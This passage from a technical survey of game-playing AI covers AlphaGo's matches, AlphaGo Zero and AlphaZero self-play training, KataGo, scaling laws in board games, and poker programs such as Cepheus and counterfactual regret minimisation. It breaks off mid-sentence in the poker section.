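### Moves 37 and 78

The most famous move of the match is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Lee had just placed a stone on the fourth line from the right edge, and AlphaGo replied with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. A shoulder hit gives the opponent territory along the side in return for influence in the centre.

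Dharna and colleagues include two first-hand accounts of the move in their collection of surprising AI behaviour. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, said in a 2020 interview that Go players learn to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator might have made a mistake.

Marc Lanctot, who also worked on AlphaGo, was watching with colleagues in London. He recalls that Lucas Baker was explaining the game to them, and that the move surprised Baker so much that he stopped talking for a moment. They then spent an hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan could be. Lanctot doesn't think he fully grasped how unexpected the move was until he saw the public reaction, which included T-shirts.

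Silver credits the move with winning the game. Outside commentary was more reserved. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, found the move intriguing but admired Lee's reply just as much. He thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame, though Lee said he never felt ahead. The two accounts from DeepMind are good evidence that the move astonished people who knew both Go and the program, but not of how much it improved AlphaGo's chances.

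In the fourth game, the surprising move came from Lee. Professionals regard his move 78, a white stone in the centre, as brilliant. AlphaGo answered it badly, made several moves that seemed to serve no purpose, and resigned after move 180.

Under the selection rule, a search of this kind can miss a strong reply because it may barely examine a move to which the policy network gives a very low probability. If a move with a probability of 0.001 is still untried after 10,000 visits to the position, the exploration term adds only 0.1 to its score. After 100 visits, which is more typical of positions deeper in the tree, the term adds only 0.01.

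The poor moves that followed probably have a different cause. A program that maximises its chance of winning does so regardless of the margin of defeat. Once every sensible move leads to a narrow loss, a crude threat can score higher in the search because some simulated opponents fail to answer it. Ordinary chess engines have a similar difficulty when they start a knight down.

### Playing to win by half a point

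AlphaGo treated a win by half a point and a win by 50 points as equally good, because its networks learned only from who had won. Under the match rules, White received 7.5 points for moving second, so no game could end in a draw. AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points over an 80% chance of winning by 20.

A program with this goal becomes cautious when it is ahead. It gains nothing from a larger lead, and a complicated fight might lose the game, so it gives up a few points to settle the position. Plaat notes that AlphaGo did this in its second game against Fan, where it rejected one move for a safer one. In the second game against Lee, commentators called move 167 a blunder because it seemed to give Lee a chance. An suggested that such slack moves might be better understood as declarations of victory.

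Lee resigned all four of his losses, so there are no final margins to compare. The effect is easier to see in the few games that the players finished. In May 2017 a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, winning the first game by half a point. That margin is very weak evidence of how close the two players were in strength.

### How much stronger was AlphaGo?

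*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), published while AlphaGo was winning the third game, relied on this indifference to points to suggest that Lee was far outclassed and that the games only looked even. Professionals who followed the first two games thought Lee was doing well until the game somehow turned. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that Lee's chances had been falling slowly all along, through small mistakes that left the visible territory about equal. He added that AlphaGo might have won even with a one-stone handicap.

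More broadly, Yudkowsky argued that if an expert thinks move X is best and AlphaGo plays Y, we should conclude that the expert has misjudged one of the moves, much as we would distrust someone who claims to see with the naked eye where share prices are heading. He also argued that people may fail to recognise a better plan even after seeing it in full. An 11th-century engineer shown a diagram of an air conditioner would probably dismiss it, because nobody then understood how pressure and heat are related. Yudkowsky did not suggest that AlphaGo was hiding its strength, since as far as he knew it had no model of human players and played as though its opponent were another AlphaGo. He also cited the program's rapid progress since October in the debate about how suddenly AI might overtake people.

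Lee then won the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note saying that AlphaGo's loss had at least partially invalidated his reading. He wrote that the games might have looked even because of a quirk of Monte Carlo search, rather than because AlphaGo played too well for people to follow. He also wrote that he had perhaps underestimated how long programs can remain better than people in most respects but flawed enough for a person to beat them sometimes. He still didn't think that AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Lee, and described it as "superhuman with bugs".

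Critics offered the simpler explanation that AlphaGo was somewhat better than Lee, that Lee outplayed it in one game, and that programs of this type play badly when they are losing. Some also objected to the word "bugs", since there was no sign that the algorithm had done anything its designers hadn't intended.

AlphaGo's 4–1 win doesn't show how much stronger it was than Lee. A program with a 60% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points, would win a five-game match by exactly 4–1 about 26% of the time. A program with a 95% chance in each game, a lead of more than 500 points, would do so about 20% of the time. Later results also reveal little about the gap, because they came from a stronger program. The version that won 60 online games in a row against professionals around New Year 2017 was, in DeepMind's view, three handicap stones stronger than the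 one that had played Lee.

The fourth game counts against Yudkowsky's rule that when the program seems to make a mistake, the expert has misjudged the move. The rule is sensible as long as the program errs much less often than the expert misreads the board. He may well be right that chess engines met this condition by 2016. But anyone applying the rule to AlphaGo would have trusted the moves that lost it the fourth game.

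### What human players learnt

Fan Hui said his defeat had made him a better player, and by March 2016 his world ranking had risen from 633rd to around 300th. Lee retired in 2019, citing the dominance of AI. Many other professionals made Go programs part of their daily training.

There is evidence that human players have improved since AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues (2023), whose work Lanctot cites, linked better decisions by human players to new moves that departed from tradition. Other researchers have found professionals converging on fewer patterns. Both findings could be true if players dropped old habits and then adopted the same replacements. Comparing play before and after AlphaGo also doesn't show how much players understand and how much they have memorised. Someone who copies a program's opening will make better moves but may not judge unfamiliar positions any better.

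In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for a change beyond particular openings. They measured "strategic tension", or how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. For each position, the Go program KataGo predicted who would end up owning each point. The researchers then added stones at random and recorded how the predictions for different groups of stones and contested areas changed together. Tension is high when many of these groups and areas are strongly linked, so that one move can affect several fights at once.

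In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Greater skill alone doesn't seem to explain the rise, since stronger players' games generally have less tension than those of beginners, who get into many crowded local fights. Random moves also produce high tension, so high tension is not in itself a sign of good play.

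The timing is only partly consistent with AlphaGo's influence. The rise began about eight years before the match in Seoul, when the best programs were no stronger than good amateurs. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search had recently appeared, but they have no comparison group of professionals who trained without computers. The peak after 2016 is more suggestive of AlphaGo's influence, and it matches earlier findings that professional openings changed fastest just after AlphaGo.

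Professionals also seem to find these positions hard. In games that were still close, their error rate rose steadily through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulated, while the programs' error rate stayed low.

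## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning from self-play alone

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol began by imitating 30 million human moves, so one could credit part of its strength to the people whose games it had studied. In October 2017 DeepMind published a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random play, learned only from games against itself, and became far stronger than the program that had beaten Lee. Two months later, AlphaZero applied almost the same method to Go, chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

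### The training loop

A single network replaces AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. For any position it outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and +1, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. As Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, training repeats a short cycle. In slightly more detail, it runs like this:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search guided by the network.
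2. For each position, it records how the search divided its visits among the moves. When the game ends, it adds the result.
3. It adjusts the network so that the move probabilities come closer to the search's division of visits, and the value comes closer to the result.
4. It goes back to step 1 with the new network.

The cycle works because a search that looks ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses. Training then teaches the network to predict the moves the search chose, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves.

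The search relies on the network's values, so both could in principle repeat the same mistake indefinitely. The results of finished games at least partly prevent this, because the rules determine them, not the network. These results matter most at the start of training, when the network's values are meaningless. Even then, searches near the end of a game can reach final positions, which have exact scores under the rules. The network can learn from these scores to judge late positions, and later searches can use that knowledge to judge earlier ones.

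The program also has to try moves that it does not yet rate highly. During training, it therefore picks each move with a probability proportional to the number of times the search visited it, instead of always playing the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the top of the search tree, so that it occasionally tries unlikely-looking moves, such as Lee's move 78.

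### One update, step by step

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the quantity that training reduces, called the loss, as

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game for the player to move (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and $v$ is the value the network predicted. The list $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ contains each move's share of the search's visits, and $\mathbf{p}$ contains the network's probabilities for the same moves. The network's adjustable weights are $\theta$, and $c$ is a small constant. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual positions.

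Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network prefers move A, but the search spends 700 of its 1,000 visits on move B.

| Move | Network before | Visits | Target | Network after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.20 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The middle term of the loss starts at

$$-(0.2\ln 0.5 + 0.7\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.2) = 1.14$$

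Training lowers the term by changing the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the network's probability minus the target, which is +0.3 for A, −0.4 for B and +0.1 for C. A step of size 0.5 against the slope changes the scores by −0.15, +0.20 and −0.05, which gives the probabilities in the last column and lowers the term to 1.02. Its minimum is 0.80, reached when the network's probabilities match the target exactly.

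The predicted value changes at the same time. If the network had predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$, and training pushes the prediction up. The result of a single game is a noisy estimate of a position's value, because the winner may have been losing until the opponent blundered, but the noise averages out over millions of games. Each of AlphaZero's updates averages over 4,096 positions and changes weights that all positions share, so the network's outputs for any one position don't change as neatly as in the table.

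### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. It ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) shows what it had learned at different stages. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups live or die. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee after several months of training.

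After 72 hours of training, DeepMind played AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul, under the same time limits as that match. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A program with a lead of 600 Elo points would win 100 games in a row about 4% of the time, so AlphaGo Zero's lead was probably larger.

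DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. It beat AlphaGo Master, the program that had defeated Ke Jie, by 89 games to 11. Its rating was 5,185, compared with just over 4,800 for Master and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. These ratings come from games between programs, so the evidence that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman is that it beat programs that had beaten the best professionals.

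Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength still came from search. When the network played the move it rated highest, without looking ahead, its rating was 3,055. That is more than 2,000 points below the full program but only about 90 below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, so the trained network alone played almost as well as the earlier program did with search.

The researchers also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, including some that it later dropped in favour of its own variations. So human knowledge of Go was largely sound, if incomplete, but a program didn't need it to become stronger than people.

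### AlphaZero in three games

AlphaZero left out several features of AlphaGo Zero that suited only Go. It did not use rotated and mirrored copies of each position, which are legitimate in Go but not in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. It predicted an expected result instead of a chance of winning, because chess games can end in draws. It also updated one network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero had replaced the network that generated its games only when a new one won at least 55% of test games against it. DeepMind used the same search settings for all three games, apart from the amount of random noise.

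In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games each against Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Zero in Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). DeepMind then repeated the tests under different conditions (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). The table gives AlphaZero's results in both sets of tests.

| Game | Training time | 2017 result | 2018 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
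| Shogi | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% |
| Go | 34 hours (2017), 13 days (2018) | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% |

AlphaZero's training took little time but a great deal of computation. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and, in 2017, another 64 to train the networks. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but generating the same games on a single TPU would have taken more than two years.

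AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search suits a neural network because the search averages many evaluations. If the network badly overrates one position in a hundred, the average hardly changes. Alpha-beta search takes the best or worst value at each level, so one large error can determine the move. This explanation is plausible, but Stockfish later succeeded with a small neural network inside an alpha-beta search, so the two can also work very well together.

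### Was the match against Stockfish fair?

Several chess experts objected to the conditions of the 2017 match. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* quotes Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Romstad said that each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not spend extra time at critical moments as it normally would. He added that the version of Stockfish was a year old, ran on more threads (64) than anyone had tested properly, and had too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", because Stockfish ran on ordinary computers and AlphaZero on chips that nobody outside Google could buy. Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero ran on a supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop.

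The 2018 match answered most of these objections. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions instead of one, and could look up exact results for endgames. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish by a similar margin, and a version with a strong opening book, although the book helped Stockfish win a fair number of games with White.

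AlphaZero scored 64% in the 2017 match and 57% in the second, which by the Elo formula cuts its lead from about 100 points to about 50. ChessBase nevertheless described the two results as roughly the same. Draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted. The critics were therefore right that the conditions had exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, though it was still the stronger program.

The hardware is harder to compare. AlphaZero used four chips, each of which DeepMind equated with a high-end graphics card. But in some matches DeepMind also gave AlphaZero less time than Stockfish, which has much the same effect as slowing its hardware. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero. Hardware could therefore explain the result only if it gave AlphaZero more than a tenfold advantage.

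### What people still supplied

AlphaZero started with no knowledge of strategy, but it had more built in than the rules of each game, which DeepMind describes as its only starting knowledge. Silver and colleagues list several additions. They matched the network's structure to the grid of the board and used the typical number of legal moves to set how much random noise to add. They also counted chess and shogi games that went on too long as draws, and used a fixed scoring rule to decide unfinished Go games.

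The method also depends on conditions that board games happen to meet, the first of which is an exact simulator. In training, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess and ran 800 simulations per move. If games averaged 100 moves, counting both sides, that makes about 3.5 trillion simulations, and the simulator had to apply the rules correctly in all of them. A small error in the simulator could teach the network to rely on something that doesn't happen in real games.

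The board and the set of possible moves stay the same from one match to the next. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of chess, shogi and Go, and the chess copy could not play shogi. The rules settle the result of every match, so no person has to judge how well the program played. The program can also play matches very quickly. Someone who played ten games of chess a day would need 12,000 years to play as many as AlphaZero did in nine hours.

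MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, reduced the need for a simulator by learning its own model of how a game unfolds. One part of the network turns the current position into a list of numbers, another predicts how that list will change after a given move, and a third estimates move probabilities and a value from the list. The search then looks ahead through these predicted lists instead of real positions. The network is trained only to predict values, good moves and rewards accurately, so the lists don't have to describe the board.

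MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and also played Atari video games without a simulator to search with. It kept the rest of the loop, including self-play in board games, tree search, and training on game results and visit counts from the search. Outside the search, it still needed an environment that applied the real rules to list the legal moves in the current position, carry out the chosen move, and determine the winner. MuZero therefore shows that a program can plan without knowing the rules, but it still had to learn by playing millions of games in such an environment.

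### How the price fell

In 2017 Romstad expected the training of such programs to remain far beyond the budgets of hobbyists and average-sized companies, though he thought a network of volunteers might manage it. Volunteers did build Leela Chess Zero, and in Go the cost fell faster than he had expected. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presents KataGo, which needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable systems. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero for Go, had used thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks. KataGo overtook it after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs.

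Part of the saving came from extracting more information from each game. Knowing who won a game of Go reveals little about which of its dozens of fights went well. KataGo's network is therefore also trained to predict which player will own each of the 361 points at the end, and what the opponent will play next. The program doesn't use these predictions to choose moves, but they give the network much more to learn from in each game.

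KataGo also searches some moves more thoroughly than others. A network needs many finished games to learn who tends to win, but careful searches to learn good moves. KataGo therefore plays most of its self-play moves after a quick search, gives a minority a full search, and trains its move probabilities only on the fully searched moves. Some other gains came from features designed specifically for Go, and Wu takes these gains as a measure of how much efficiency a purely general method still gives up.

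*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a later study of KataGo's weaknesses, estimates that the original run took the equivalent of 513 days on one V100, a data-centre GPU, and that KataGo's latest networks at the time had taken more than 15,000 such days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, the original run would cost about $25,000 and the latest networks more than $720,000. So the price of reaching a given strength fell steeply, but the strongest program kept using more computation.

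*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still treats KataGo as the closest precedent for self-play with limited computing resources, but warns that the way KataGo divides computation may not suit chess, because finishing more long Go games is a different aim from searching more chess positions.

### Exchanging training for search

These programs differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how strength depends on computation alone. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, isolated the effect by training about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones varied the board size from 3×3 to 9×9, the network size and the length of training. A program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9 provided a fixed reference point.

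Jones found that strength rose smoothly with training computation on every board, without the sudden jumps one might expect if a program had discovered a decisive new idea. The best programs gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation until they approached perfect play. Each step up in board size, for example from 8×8 to 9×9, multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards also predicted those on larger boards well.

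Jones summarises the slope by saying that a program with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two thirds of the time. The same would be true if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won, because a player with two draws against one would hold the highest number two times in three. Jones suggests that training might therefore amount to collecting strategies and playing the best one, but calls the match a coincidence for now. The match is also only approximate, since a slope of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase implies a win rate of 70% for a twofold advantage and 95% for a tenfold one, while the random-number game gives 67% and 91%.

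A program can also use computation during play, to search ahead. Jones found that with ten times as much training, a program could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. For example, a program that had needed to examine 150 positions per move would then need only about 10. This trade-off held until the program was no longer looking ahead at all. Jones was surprised that gaining strength through search did not take much less computation than gaining it through training. The explanation Jones offers is that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

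Whether extra training or more search uses less computation overall depends on how often the program will play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) puts the computation needed to examine one position with one of Jones's networks at about 4 million arithmetic operations, so examining 150 positions takes about $6 \times 10^8$. If the original training took $10^{16}$ operations, multiplying it by ten takes another $9 \times 10^{16}$ and saves nearly $6 \times 10^8$ on every later move. The savings match the extra training after roughly 160 million moves. Search therefore uses far less computation for a single championship match, but extra training may use less for a program that millions of people use.

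Search can improve a network's play only up to a limit. In Jones's tests, which went up to 512 positions per move, each network improved quickly at first as search increased, then levelled off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* fits a curve with bends to these data and predicts the later points from the earlier ones. But a good fit to one game with a known ceiling is weak evidence of how long more search would keep helping in Go.

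### Larger networks, and where they get worse

Jones's slope is not the same for every game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs for two small games in which players try to form a line of pieces: Connect Four and Pentago, where players also rotate part of the board after each move. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the amounts of computation used to train two players, each with a network of the best size for its budget, the first player's expected score is

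$$E = \frac{1}{1+(C_2/C_1)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.55 in both games, compared with about 1.3 for Jones's Hex programs. At 0.55, twice the computation gives an expected score of only 59%, and a tenfold increase adds 220 Elo points instead of the 500 in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the figures differ so much. They suggest the cause may be the games themselves or the design of the networks, since Jones made networks both wider and deeper while they varied only the width. Until someone separates these causes, the Hex figure can't be used as a general estimate of how much computation improves play.

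Network size followed a similar rule when computation was plentiful, with an exponent of about 0.88. Improvement stopped only when programs came close to perfect play. The results also show that with ten times the computation, the best network is about four times as large. This only weakly suggests that the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much too small and that DeepMind could have used its computation better, because it compares large networks for Go and chess with tiny ones for much simpler games.

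Larger networks don't always help. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that programs for checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds, improved with network size up to a point and then got worse. The Oware programs had not reached perfect play, because others trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

The cause is probably how often each position appears in training. In Connect Four, the board fills up in increasingly varied ways, so the most common positions are those near the start. In checkers and Oware, pieces leave the board, and many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. Small Oware networks learned mainly the openings, while larger ones predicted late positions better and early ones worse. This is a bad trade-off because a short search can solve most endgames without the network, and good judgement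 matters most in the opening.

The largest Oware network's errors on early positions fell at first and then grew towards the end of training, while its errors on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that late positions are easier to retain because their outcome is settled, while the correct value of an opening position shifts as the program improves. Games of chess and Go usually end with many pieces or stones on the board, so they may avoid this forgetting. The explanation is incomplete, because removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem in Oware.

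## Heads-up poker: Cepheus, DeepStack and Libratus

AlphaZero's search relies on the fact that a position in chess or Go has the same value however the players reached it. This is not true of poker, where a bet's value depends on which cards the opponent thinks the bettor may hold, and so on what the bettor would have done with other cards. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) points out that the best play in one part of a game may even depend on how a player would act in parts that the game never reaches.

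The programs in this section play heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up in three stages, with four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. Before the deal, one player must bet a big blind and the other a small blind of half that size. Bet sizes are fixed in limit hold'em, while in no-limit a player can bet any number of chips up to their whole stack, which is 200 big blinds in most research.

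Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb per hand). A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750, because the blinds cost 1,000 and 500 on alternate hands. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues write in *DeepStack* (2017) that professionals consider a win rate of 50 sizable.

### Why a perfect player bluffs

Suppose Ann and Ben have reached the last round with 100 chips in the pot. Ann's hand either can't lose or can't win, and Ben doesn't know which. She can bet 100 chips or check, which means betting nothing and comparing hands. If she bets, Ben can call or fold.

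Ben has to pay 100 chips for a chance to win 200, the pot plus Ann's bet. If a share $x$ of Ann's bets are bluffs, calling earns him on average

$$200x - 100(1-x)$$

Folding earns him 0, and the two are equal when $x = 1/3$. If Ann bluffed more than that, Ben should call every time, and if she bluffed less, he should always fold. Ann's side works the same way. With a losing hand, she earns 0 by checking. If Ben calls with probability $y$, a bluff earns her

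$$100(1-y) - 100y$$

which is 0 when $y = 1/2$. If Ben called less often, Ann should bluff with every losing hand, and if he called more often, she should never bluff. Only when one third of Ann's bets are bluffs and Ben calls half the time does neither have a reason to change.

To see what bluffing is worth, suppose Ann's hand is equally likely to be good or bad. She bets all her good hands and half her bad ones, so one bet in three is a bluff. Ben calls half the time. Her good hands win 100 chips when he folds and 200 when he calls, and her bad hands win nothing on average, so she makes 75 overall. If she never bluffed, Ben would fold to every bet and she would make only 50. If she bet every hand, Ben would always call and she would also make 50. Her bluffs earn nothing on average, but they give Ben a reason to call some of her good hands.

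Ann bluffs because bluffing wins the most chips against an opponent who responds as well as possible. This calculation includes no instruction to deceive anyone. In their founding work on game theory, Émile Borel and John von Neumann looked for a mathematical reason for bluffing in poker.

### Learning from regret

Full-sized poker has too many situations to solve the indifference equations by hand. Most poker programs instead build on regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000 (Neller and Lanctot, *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, 2013). The regret for an action is how much better the player would have done by choosing it. After each round, the player adds up the regrets for each action, then chooses actions in the next round with probabilities proportional to these totals, treating negative totals as zero.

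In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player throws rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have tied for 0 and scissors would have won for +1, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The next policy plays them with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If the player then throws scissors and loses to rock, that round's regrets are 1, 2 and 0, which brings the totals to 1, 3 and 2 and the policy to 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

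The latest policy may go on chasing the opponent's recent throws forever, but the average policy settles down. Nebel and Mattmüller, in *Game Theory*, state the result: if both players of a zero-sum game use regret matching, their average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. The reason is short. Let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the two average policies, and suppose that neither player's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$. Then no fixed policy would have improved either player's average result by more than $\varepsilon$. Adding the two statements gives

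$$\max_p u(p,\bar q) - \min_q u(\bar p,q) \le 2\varepsilon$$

The value of the game lies between the two terms on the left, so neither average policy has an exploitability above $2\varepsilon$. Regret matching guarantees that $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

Applying this directly to poker would mean keeping a regret for every complete policy. Even Leduc poker, the miniature game that Timbers and colleagues used, has more than $10^{86}$ deterministic policies. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), introduced in 2007, instead keeps a regret for each action in each situation. If all these regrets become small on average, so does the regret for the whole policy.

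The word "counterfactual" refers to how CFR weights the hidden possibilities. It asks how likely the deal and the opponent's choices would make each one if the player had done everything possible to reach the situation. Kuhn poker, a research game with three cards, gives a small example. Each player puts in one chip and receives a jack, queen or king, and either may bet one more chip. Suppose a program holds the queen and faces a bet from an opponent who currently bets every king and half of all jacks. The king has weight 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the jack 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Folding loses one chip either way, while calling loses two to the king and wins two from the jack:

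$$\text{fold: } -0.5 - 0.25 = -0.75 \qquad \text{call: } -1 + 0.5 = -0.5$$

If the program has been folding and calling equally often, its average is −0.625. The regret is +0.125 for calling and −0.125 for folding, so the program will call more. That makes bluffing with a jack less profitable, so the opponent will bluff less. Calling and folding with a queen are equally good when the opponent bluffs with one jack in three. CFR repeats these updates for both players at every decision in the game. In two-player zero-sum games, its average policy converges to a Nash equilibrium if the average in each situation is weighted by how often the player's own choices lead there.

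### Cepheus and the lifetime test

In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta used a variant of CFR to produce Cepheus, a nearly perfect player of heads-up limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation. The game has $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ decision points after merging those that differ only by symmetry, such as swapped suits. Storing the policy and regrets directly would have taken 262 terabytes, so the researchers compressed them to 11 terabytes.

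CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, resets negative regrets to zero, so the algorithm can return to an action that did badly early on as soon as that action proves useful. The latest policy was also less exploitable than the average policy, so Cepheus plays the latest. A cluster of 200 computers made 1,579 passes through the game in 68.5 days, using about 900 years of processor time.

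The result has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved", by which they mean that a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, always choosing the best reply to Cepheus. That makes about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb, so luck alone could account for an average of up to

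$$1.64 \times \frac{5{,}000}{\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}} \approx 1.05 \text{ mbb per hand}$$

at the 95% level. Cepheus is just below that threshold. Even after such a lifetime, the perfect opponent would have more than a 1 in 20 chance of being behind.

Because exploitability can be computed in limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues could also check how well matches had measured the strength of earlier programs. The table shows how many mbb per hand some of these programs lose to their best possible opponent and to Cepheus.

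| Program | Loss to best opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean, 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 | 106 | 8 |

Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008, but a perfect exploiter would have beaten it at almost five times the win rate that professionals consider sizable. The 2009 version of Hyperborean was nearly twice as exploitable as Polaris, yet it did slightly better against Cepheus. Results against an equilibrium player such as Cepheus are therefore a poor guide to how exploitable a program is.

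Matches against people provide less evidence about Cepheus. Visitors to its website played more than 3.5 million hands, but many left after a few. For players with at least 500 hands, the researchers used half of each player's hands to rank the players and the other half to measure their results, so that luck in the ranking would not affect the measurement. The top-ranked fifth lost 87 mbb per hand. These players were not necessarily professionals, so the case that Cepheus is superhuman rests on its low exploitability.

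Cepheus also resolved some questions that human players had argued about. The dealer, who acts first before the shared cards appear, has an advantage worth about 88 mbb per hand. When Cepheus plays a hand as the dealer, it almost always opens with a raise rather than a call, as most experts had advised. But it hardly ever makes the last permitted raise in that first round as the dealer, even with two aces, whereas some strong players did so with many hands.

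### Large flaws in the best no-limit programs

No-limit hold'em is too large for CFR to visit every decision point even once. Until 2016 the leading programs solved a much smaller game, with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and applied its solution to the full game. The smaller game treated groups of similar hands as identical and included only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bet $101 and the smaller game included only $100, the program responded as if the bet had been $100.

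In 2015 one such program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands. The programs improved, at least against each other, and in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition every match between the top three was decided by less than 24 mbb per hand. But *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) showed that an opponent who knew such a program's policy could win very large amounts from it.

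Local best response plays against the program while looking only one action ahead. It starts by treating every pair of private cards the program could hold as equally likely, excluding pairs that contain a card it can see. It then uses the program's exact policy to update these probabilities after each of the program's actions. If the program would make a certain bet every time it held a strong hand but only a tenth of the time it held a weak one, seeing that bet makes each strong hand ten times as likely as each weak one. Before each move, the method estimates what each action would earn if neither side bet again.

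Suppose the pot is 100 and local best response wins 40% of the time if both players check to the end. Checking is worth 40 chips. If it bets 100, the program folds 60% of its possible hands, and local best response beats the remaining hands 30% of the time. The bet is worth

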